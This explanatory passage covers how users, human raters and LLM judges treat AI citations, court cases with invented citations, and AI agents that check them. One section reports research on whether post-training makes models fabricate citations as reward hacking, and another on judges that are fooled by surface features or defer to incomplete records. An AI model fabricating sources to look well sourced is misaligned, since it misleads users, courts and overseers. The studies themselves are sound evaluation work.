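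Browsing records suggest that people check sources much less often than surveys indicate. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who let researchers track them through an app. Google produced an AI summary for 18% of their searches, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

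The 1% figure may be too low. Pew ran the searches again in April to find out what each results page had contained, and Google could have changed a summary in the meantime. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three sources, and some clicks on ordinary results may have been attempts to check the summary. Many searches are for things nobody would bother to check. But even if the true rate were several times as high, most people would still be reading these summaries without opening the sources.

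People who see summaries may click less simply because they ask different questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) and found that the gap in clicks on ordinary results persisted after they controlled for the length and wording of the search and for individual habits. They caution that such data cannot show that the summaries caused the gap.

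A newer field experiment provides causal evidence. Agarwal (2026) and his co-author Ananya Sen used a browser extension to remove Google's summaries for a randomly chosen group. The trade site PPC Land reports 1,065 participants, and the researchers write in ProMarket that they observed people for two weeks in early 2026. Summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. This suggests that people often read a summary instead of a source, rather than just choosing a different link.

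People predict that they would click more often than Pew observed. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey, conducted by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which 34% said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an AI summary. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would do so there. These figures are not directly comparable with Pew's, because Ipsos measured the share of people who said they would click and Pew measured the share of visits in which people did. Still, counting people rather than visits is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 34% and 1%.

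*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high, including with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

Readers rarely followed references even before AI answers. For four weeks in 2019, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers, excluding editors, used references on the English Wikipedia (*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, 2020). Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, and 93% of the cited links got no clicks. They hovered over a footnote to see the reference in 1.4% of page views. They clicked on references more often in shorter articles and in lower-quality ones. Piccardi and colleagues infer that people often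 use references to find information that the article lacks, so only some of these clicks are attempts to check a claim.

| Setting | What people did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Checked sources when they had them | 64% of cases |
| Theta, online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | Opened at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
| Chatbot with links, some of them random (Ding and colleagues) | Hovered over a link's numeral | 10% of answers with links |
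| Google's AI summaries (Pew Research Center) | Clicked on a cited source | 1% of visits |
| Wikipedia (Piccardi and colleagues) | Clicked on a reference | 0.29% of page views |

The rates are for different actions and different units, so only the large differences between them mean much. People checked most when a researcher was watching and had suggested asking for sources, and least when browsing for their own purposes. Kim and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they think aloud for a researcher. Their online experiment may also overstate everyday checking, since participants were asked to find the right answer and forbidden to look anywhere else. If so, real, accurate sources would protect people from wrong answers less in practice than they did in the experiment.

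Low rates of checking probably matter less on Wikipedia than with a chatbot. At the average rate, about 29 of every 10,000 views of an article would include a click on a reference, and any of those readers could correct an error for everyone who comes later. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if the tenant does not check hers, probably nobody will.

### Open, paywalled or only named

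None of these experiments varied access by showing people the same source as an open page, behind a paywall, or only as a name. Some indirect evidence comes from Wikipedia, where Piccardi and colleagues compared references that readers clicked with nearby ones on the same page that they did not click. In articles on science and technology, readers were more likely to click references with words such as "free" and "pdf", and less likely to click those that mentioned JSTOR, a journal library that mostly requires a subscription.

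Readers may have been avoiding sources they expected to be closed. However, the words in a reference and the sentence it supports predicted clicks only slightly better than chance, and JSTOR's articles may interest fewer people than a free introduction does. Clicks also don't measure belief, since a reader who skips a JSTOR reference may believe the sentence it supports just as much as if she had read the article.

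A test that used Theta's right and wrong answers to compare closed sources with open ones could measure reliance as well as trust. If sources help because people can read them, people should accept fewer wrong answers only when they can open the pages. If people accepted more wrong answers with closed sources than with none, citing a closed database would leave readers like the tenant worse off than citing nothing.

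## Raters and automated judges that score citations unopened

Developers use people's choices between pairs of AI answers to train and rank models, so these choices can affect the answers other people get later. When members of the public voted on answers with web links, they favoured those with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Researchers who voted on answers to scientific questions marked down repeated citations and faulty reference lists, which a reader can notice without opening a source. Developers also use language models as judges. The appearance of a reference affects these models' judgments, and an incomplete record of which documents are current can mislead them. It is unclear whether training on such judgments makes models fabricate citations.

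### How votes become scores

Preference data records which of two answers to the same question a judge chose. Developers typically use it to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a judge would choose, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher with the reward model. Nobody has to define a good answer, which helps with qualities that are hard to put into words. But the reason for a choice is generally unknown, perhaps even to the judge, as Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. If judges favour answers that look well sourced, a model can learn to make its answers look that way.

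Websites that rank chatbots use the same kind of data. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each chatbot has a strength, s, and the chance that A's answer beats B's depends on the difference in strength, d:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s_A − s_B

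If two answers have equal strength, each has a 50% chance of winning. If answer A's strength is 0.5 higher than the other's, A wins 62% of the time, and if it is 1 higher, A wins 73% of the time. The strengths are the values that best fit the recorded votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extends the formula to separate style from substance. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, added terms for visible differences between the two answers:

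d = (s_A − s_B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is one such difference, for example in length, and its weight w shows how strongly that difference is associated with winning. LMSYS computes the difference in length as (A − B) ÷ (A + B) and then normalizes the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 count as very different. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh. LMSYS cautions that longer answers may also be better in substance, so a large weight doesn't prove that style won the votes.

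### Voters with clickable links

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had users compare chatbots that search the web. Over seven weeks, starting in March 2025, they used a separate tab on Chatbot Arena to collect 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Users saw two answers side by side, with clickable citations and an expandable list of links, and could vote at any time. A vote recorded only the user's preference. To check that users were not voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. They agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

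Users favoured answers with more citations, though the number of citations had a smaller weight (0.209) than length (0.334). LMArena's *Search Arena*, an earlier report on about 7,000 of the votes, shows that the preference for citations remained significant after controlling for length and for the kinds of websites cited. The preference was strongest when people asked for an analysis, and not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help fixing a program. The choice of sites mattered less. Answers that linked to programming sites, blogs or social media won slightly more often, and those that linked to Wikipedia won slightly less often.

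Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether it mattered that citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims, compare each claim with its cited page, and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

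How much these weights affect an answer's chance of winning depends on the scale of z. Miroyan and colleagues follow LMSYS's method, but LMSYS's post doesn't define "normalize". It probably means dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the difference typically varies across pairs of answers. If so, a weight of 0.29 means that between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation ahead in supporting citations wins 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.29)) = 57.2% of the time. If z were just (A − B) ÷ (A + B), an answer with twice as many citations as its rival would have a z of 1/3 and a much smaller advantage.

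| Kind of citation | Weight | Win rate when one standard deviation ahead | Win rate with twice as many, if z is the plain fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.29 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant | 0.27 | 56.7% | 52.2% |

Under both readings, the two kinds of citation have almost the same effect, and Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between them. But because z is a proportion, the weights compare the effects of typical differences in each kind of citation, not the effect of adding one citation. For example, z is small when one answer has nine supporting citations and the other has eight, but as large as possible when one answer has one irrelevant citation and the other has none. Longer answers also contain more claims, so they tend to have more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues mention adding only the three counts to this part of the analysis.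 If they did not control for length here, a preference for longer answers could explain some of the similarity between the two effects.

Many of the irrelevant citations were also less obviously wrong than the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment on trust. Some pages were loosely related to the claim, and some claims went slightly beyond what the page contained. A voter would have had to read the page closely to notice either problem. The analysis excluded pages that could not be downloaded because of access restrictions, licensing or technical problems, so it provides little evidence about paywalled sources such as the tenant's database.

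Miroyan and colleagues say all of these findings are correlational. Models that cite more may also search more widely and give better answers, and users may be voting for the better answers. But if the citations themselves win votes, the effect is large enough to change a ranking. Search Arena converts model strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a weight of 0.27 is worth about 47 points per standard deviation, and only 37 points separated the best model in the 2025 ranking from the fourth. When LMArena controlled for the number of citations, several models with different ranks became tied. The ranking matters more now, because LMArena's *Search Arena* (2026) ranking from late January was based on 183,043 votes.

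### Researchers with access to the papers

Hou and colleagues found two sets of votes suited to their analysis, both on cited answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons covering 23 models from SciArena, which contains the votes of 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied another 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level training, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges in both sets had access to the cited sources.

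Hou and colleagues analyze the number of citations separately from their diversity, which they measure with Shannon's index. If pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i, diversity is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, and an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and citing each of them three times raises the number of citations from 4 to 12 without changing the score.

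They also controlled for length and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects. A mismatch is a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no citation points to. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork are language models that Hou and colleagues asked to judge the same pairs.

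| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | SciArena: length | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number | ResearchQA: mismatches | ResearchQA: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +11.7* | −6.5* | −10.1* | +21.4* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +7.8* | +0.7 | +0.1 | +9.1* |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +8.8* | +1.5 | −2.3 | +11.2* |
| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +4.3 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +5.9* |
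| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

In both sets, researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. On SciArena the preference for diversity is small and barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 3.51 points. The effects on ResearchQA are larger but harder to interpret, because every comparison is between the same two models and the analysis does not account for each model's overall quality. A preference for one model's other qualities could therefore appear as an effect of how it cites.

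The negative effect of the number of citations seems to contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to win more often. This is probably partly because the two analyses measure different things. Hou and colleagues hold diversity constant, so their result is mostly about citing the same papers repeatedly. In Search Arena, an answer with more citations could be citing more websites, which the researchers also liked. An answer that cites additional papers gains from greater diversity but loses from the higher number, and Hou and colleagues do not report the net effect.

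How the answers were produced could also matter. In SciArena, both models received the same retrieved papers, so an answer with more citations did not draw on a wider search. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its votes with a larger amount of web content and 57.6% with a medium amount, and it cited more sources with the larger amount. Search Arena's voters may therefore have been rewarding the information that a wider search found.

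The voters also differed. A researcher who knows a field may recognise that a fourth citation to the same survey adds nothing, while an anonymous visitor comparing laptops has less reason to care. Many SciArena answers also print several authors and years mid-sentence, which makes heavily cited text tiresome to read. But the citation format can't be the whole explanation, because ResearchQA's answers mostly use short numbered citations, and more citations counted against them too.

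Access to the sources does not explain the difference, since Search Arena's voters also had links they could click. Both analyses used votes rather than clicks, so they cannot show how often anyone opened a source. The strongest evidence that researchers paid attention to citations is the 10.1-point penalty for mismatches, but a reader can spot a mismatch without opening any papers, for example when a citation is numbered 9 and the list has only six entries. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may judge citations by lazy rules of thumb, and they recommend clearer instructions and tools that show judges the relevant passages.

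### Language models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose between two answers. Hou and colleagues used four models as judges, each with between 27 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Skywork is a reward model, trained specifically to judge answers, and the other three are general-purpose models. Each received the question and the two answers and had to consider "relevance, accuracy, clarity, and appropriate use of citations". None could open the cited papers, so they had to judge accuracy from the answers and what they had learned in training.

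All four models favoured diverse citations on SciArena more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork heavily penalised answers with more citations, while the number of citations had no significant effect on Gemma's or Qwen's judgements. The three general-purpose models preferred longer answers in both sets. No judge reacted significantly to mismatches, although a mismatch is one of the few citation errors that a judge can detect without the papers. A developer who replaced human judges with one of these models would therefore reward different habits depending on the model.

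In a further test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. They replaced publication years with future or wrong past years, shuffled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles. The changes to years and titles made every judge less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses reduced its chances by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

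This is almost the reverse of what would matter to a reader who wants to check the citations. A reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong year, but a wrong address leads to the wrong paper. A judge without the papers may be unable to detect swapped addresses, unless an address contains part of a title. Wrong past years also hurt an answer more than future years did, although a future date is plainly an error and a wrong past year looks normal. The reference list clearly affected the judgments, but a judge checking validity would hardly treat an impossible date as the lesser fault. The judges may have marked down references that looked old, though on SciArena the age of the citations made no significant difference to any judge.

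### A judge with an incomplete record

Hou and colleagues suggest giving language-model judges access to the cited documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested a similar approach in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* and found that the judges often disregarded the documents when an official-looking record contradicted them.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described automated judges that favoured answers because of their position, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. Shah and colleagues review several more recent studies that found authority bias, the tendency to believe a claim because of who or what seems to back it. Judges shown earlier scores moved their own towards them, even when told to ignore them. Models checking code for security flaws missed more of them after false assurances from another tool. Models answering legal questions relied on false sources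 that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible. The bias is not universal, since judges given a wrong model answer often ignored it. Most of these experiments used invented false information, whereas Shah and colleagues used a record that was accurate but had gaps, as many real records do.

The test used internet standards known as RFCs, whose publisher keeps an index of which document has replaced which. The researchers took 48 replacements from the index. For each one, they wrote a question, such as which document specifies a certain protocol on a certain date, and an answer that cited the old document even though its replacement had appeared by then. They also added similar but correct answers, which a judge that objects to every old citation would get wrong. Some of these cited the old document on a date when it was still current, and others cited an old document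 that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

Each of the four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old document and the newer one. Shah and colleagues had removed sentences that said the old document had been replaced, so the judges had to infer it. In some conditions the judges also saw a line from the publisher's record giving the cited document's status. With the correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup in the record would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that 24 replaced documents appeared as "in force". They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

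| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Errors caught with the incomplete record, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four did worse with the record than without it. A lookup in the incomplete record would have caught none of the 24, and Gemini and Gemma caught almost none, although they had been given the evidence. The same drop appeared when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the record. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help.

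Two other changes helped: presenting the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. With these, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the errors they had missed, though Claude's improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13. The judges that caught more errors also went back to objecting to documents that were still current, which a newer document had updated but not replaced.

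Deferring to a record can be reasonable. Suppose a judge is 90% sure from the texts that a document has been replaced. In the damaged record, half of the replaced documents and all of the current ones appear as "in force", so that status is twice as likely for a current document. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should fall only to about 82%, still high enough to object. If just one replacement in 100 were missing from the record, the judge's confidence should fall to about 8%, and the judge would be right to accept the answer. The judges could not tell from the line how complete the record was, so some deference made sense. But this deference means an automated check can miss the same errors that the record misses.

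The judges' performance without the record was less impressive than the table suggests. Whenever a judge mistook an update for a replacement, the two documents had nearly identical titles, and a further analysis suggests that the judges treated similarity between documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. That shortcut works well for these standards, because a replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract, but it might fail elsewhere. Shah and colleagues do not claim that language-model judges defer to records in general, and they cannot say why these four did. The same kind of problem can arise when a later decision overrules a court judgment. An automated checker could approve the tenant's answer just because a database has not yet recorded the later case.

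### Whether rewards produce fabricated citations

If judges reward citations without opening them, training could teach a model to produce citations whether or not the sources exist. This would be reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for the real goal (here, an answer that looks sourced) while doing worse on the goal itself (an answer that is sourced). Naboulsi tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), using 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. He registered his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

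Naboulsi compared twelve versions of the same models saved at different stages of training, and later added three more. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and, using preference data, to give answers that judges prefer. Across the original twelve versions, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models. The difference between these two changes was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 points with all fifteen versions included. Because the base models' rate fell, the rise in post-trained models must have been smaller than 47.8 points. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations,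 so Naboulsi relies on the rise in post-trained models rather than the fall in base models.

A request for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, with more room for mistakes. Naboulsi therefore compared it with a prompt that demanded a similarly long answer without mentioning citations. The request for citations had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in his corrected analysis and 12.6 points in his registered one. Both figures suggest that length does not fully explain the effect, but the size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the corrections.

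Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model only on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When he held the number of citations fixed, he found that the preference model was rewarding quantity. This shows that a careless judge would favour the models that fabricate more. The companies' own reward models may not work this way, but votes like those in Search Arena would push them in that direction. Miroyan and colleagues propose training reward models on these votes, possibly combined with objective measures of whether citations support the text.

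One of Naboulsi's main predictions failed: post-training did not increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. Some of his questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can't produce the right citation for either. If fabrication is a response to rewards, he argued, the model's behavior on the two should differ, because an honest answer to an unanswerable question looks different from an honest answer to an obscure one. The experiment's chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered was 73% with twelve versions and 83% with fifteen, and the estimate with fifteen was slightly negative.

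Naboulsi's answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results. A post-trained model asked for sources tries to provide them, and makes them up if it doesn't know any, whereas a base model often ignores the request. Instruction-following also comes from training, but if it is the explanation, the model would fabricate citations even if no judge had ever favoured an answer for having more of them. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe, which rewards a guess over a blank, could also contribute, and Naboulsi thinks his experiments complement their argument.

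Naboulsi's fabrication rates may not apply to leading systems. Naboulsi tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters that anyone can download, and they almost never declined, even when the prompt allowed it. In a study of a different kind of shortcut, newer and stronger models declined up to 27% of the time when allowed to. In Naboulsi's study, a language model with web search decided whether each citation was real, and one person labelled the examples used to check its decisions. Its searches worked less well during part of the data collection, and it failed to confirm some real works, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

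To establish that rewards cause fabrication, he writes, researchers would have to vary the reward during training. They could train two copies of the same base model, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations that someone has looked up and found to be real. If the first copy then fabricated far more than the second on the same questions, obedience alone could not explain the difference.

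## Court filings that cite invented cases, and software to catch them

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawsuit against an airline, was the first widely known case in which a chatbot's inventions reached a court. Lawyers submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had made up, with quotations, and kept defending them after the judge questioned whether they existed. The ruling allows lawyers to use reliable AI tools but holds them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. It also lists the harms of fake opinions: the other side spends time and money exposing them, the court has less time for other work, the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and real judges are named on decisions they never wrote. Judge Watkins quoted this list in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), when the Georgia Court of Appeals faced the same problem.

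Invented citations are older than chatbots, but they used to be rare. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, mention one from 2009 and count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Their count combines cases they tracked themselves with a public database kept by Damien Charlotin. It includes only filings in which somebody noticed and reported the problem, so it can grow because people file more invented cases or because judges and opponents check more carefully. It also does not show what share of all filings is affected. People who represent themselves account for a growing share of the known cases.

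### Three AI reviews and no reading

In June 2025, the New York lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark lawsuit against his client, Affable Avenue. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against Affable in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments.

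Feldman told Judge Failla that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He used vLex, a legal research tool with some AI features, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, then AI once more. He never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the software had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not find this credible and concluded that AI had invented the cases. Because so much of Feldman's account is in doubt, his brief is not a fair test of how well such tools detect fake citations. The source of the errors did not affect the outcome, because lawyers in federal court must read the cases they cite, and Feldman admitted that he had not.

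He also blamed the cost of access. He had subscribed to a research service called Casetext, but gave it up because of the price after Thomson Reuters bought it and merged it into Westlaw, its much larger legal database. He could still use Westlaw or its rival Lexis at a bar association's law library, and sometimes did, but he said he had no time to do so for this brief. Nearly a quarter of the cases it cited were invented and his client's whole defence was at stake, so a trip to the library would have been worth the time.

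Feldman's bad brief led to a lost case because he kept filing false citations. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he replied with a letter contrasting his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. A quotation the letter attributed to *Mata* came from an article about the case on a law firm's website. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief that cited an invented case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, with a volume and page number that lead to a ruling in an unrelated criminal case. Feldman complained that not everyone has access to Westlaw or Lexis, which Failla accepted as true but irrelevant. The case Feldman had meant to cite was a published decision that he and other lawyers had already cited correctly in the same lawsuit.

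The fake citations do not seem to have persuaded anyone. Two days after the first brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the lawsuit, emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He later also spotted the invented *Himmelstein* case. National Law Review (2026) reports that in October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay him $38,877.59 in fees and costs. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman works alone and has limited means. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the fees he requested cover about 73 hours of work, including the time he spent on the request. National Law Review suggests that such awards could give lawyers a financial reason to check each other's citations. They would still have to do the work before knowing whether a court would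 make the other lawyer pay.

Affable had relied on its lawyer, and the law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, says the company's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

### Invented cases in a court's own order

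A Georgia judge failed to catch invented cases in a divorce dispute. The husband had obtained the divorce in 2022 after giving notice of the lawsuit by publication instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. In 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial court refused to reopen the divorce and cited two of the seven cases in its order.

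The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders. Watkins made no finding about who or what put the cases into the order and could only speculate that AI had written the lawyer's later brief.

| Document | Who could have looked up the cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's response | His lawyer | All seven cited cases appear to be invented |
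| Trial court's order | The judge, and the lawyer who apparently drafted it | The order relied on two of the seven |
| Wife's appeal | The wife's side | She pointed out that the two cases did not exist |
| Husband's brief on appeal | His lawyer | Of 15 citations, seven were to invented cases and four to irrelevant ones |
| Decision on appeal | The Court of Appeals | The judges could not find the cases and threw out the order |

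The wife's side could also have looked up the seven cases before the trial judge ruled, though the appeal decision does not mention whether anyone did. The husband's lawyer had the clearest warning, because the wife had told the court that the cases in the order were fictitious before the lawyer wrote her appeal brief. The brief did not respond to this, and cited another invented case in requesting attorney's fees. The Court of Appeals fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could.

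The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption by showing that both cases cited in the trial court's order were fictitious. If she had been unable to look them up, the presumption would have stood and she would probably have lost.

Watkins thought the 73% share of bogus citations in the husband's brief was consistent with the use of a general-purpose chatbot. He compared it with a Stanford study in which such models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the Stanford figure measures wrong answers about what courts decided, not invented citations, and comes from older models such as GPT-3.5.

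### How often ChatGPT invents a case

Liu and colleagues measured invented citations more directly. They collected real filings with AI-generated errors, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each model had been the default in the free version, so people without a lawyer were likely to use it. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page number.

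The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, significantly higher than for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Suppose a document has 11 citations, roughly the average in the experiment if each model answered each prompt once. If each citation independently has the same chance p of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − p)^11.

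| Model | Invented citations | Chance of at least one in a document with 11 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

The last column is only a guide, because invented cases probably cluster in certain documents, which would make them less likely in the rest. The rates are minimums because they leave out citations to real cases that do not support the claim. A reader can discover that problem only by reading the decision.

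Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited a median of more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105. The choice of cases cannot fully explain why newer models make more mistakes, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rate. It may still contribute, since Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled widely cited papers best. The series ends in late 2025 and may not predict how the newest models behave.

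Even a falling error rate might not reduce the work for courts. Liu and colleagues point to an argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more documents. If the number of citations doubled while the error rate fell by a third, judges and opponents would face a third more invented cases.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues built a test with 1,300 short texts to find out whether software could take over some of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a particular case decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

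They sorted errors into five types, based on real filings. The table shows how many of each the full set contains, and what share two AI models found when they could search for the cases. (The researchers tested them on 390 of the 1,300 texts.)

| Error | Example | Number | GPT-5 found | Gemini 2.5 Flash found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A volume and page in a series of law reports that does not exist | 158 | 100% | 100% |
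| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson*, with the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick* | 189 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | "Resides within" instead of "falls within" | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | A real case cited for something it did not decide | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |

GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made up the names of the law reports and a model could recognise some of the citations as false without searching. Invented citations in actual court filings are often more plausible. Feldman's *Himmelstein* citation, for example, used a real series of reports and a page that exists.

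Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented content the type most likely to distort the result of a case. In one real filing, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision as requiring people who sue for defamation to show the precise words used against them, although the decision does not discuss the subject. The case exists and its name and number are correct, so someone who only looks it up will not notice the error. The same check would not reveal Feldman's misattributed quotation from *Mata*.

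Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own next step, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of a decision. It kept a running list of what it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled, and had at most 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 used 15.3 on average, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. Of the errors GPT-5 missed, 36.7% were still unchecked when it ran out of steps. It wasted some steps repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, so checking it this way could take thousands of steps.

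### What the headline scores leave out

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that the GPT-5 agent had 84.4% recall and an F1 score of 55.0%. Recall is the share of errors the agent found. Anyone who has to deal with its alarms will also want to know its precision, which is the share of alarms that pointed to a real error. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

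Solving for precision gives:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, which agrees with the 40.8% precision in the full results. Without tools, it found only 58, and its precision was slightly lower, at 36.9%.

Claude Code, a commercial agent that ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, was more selective. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, so for every 100 errors, it found 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. It had the higher F1 score, 68.8%, but F1 does not reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lawyer about to file a brief may prefer GPT-5, since looking up a real case takes minutes and filing an invented one can lose the lawsuit. A court clerk who has to screen hundreds of briefs may prefer Claude Code.

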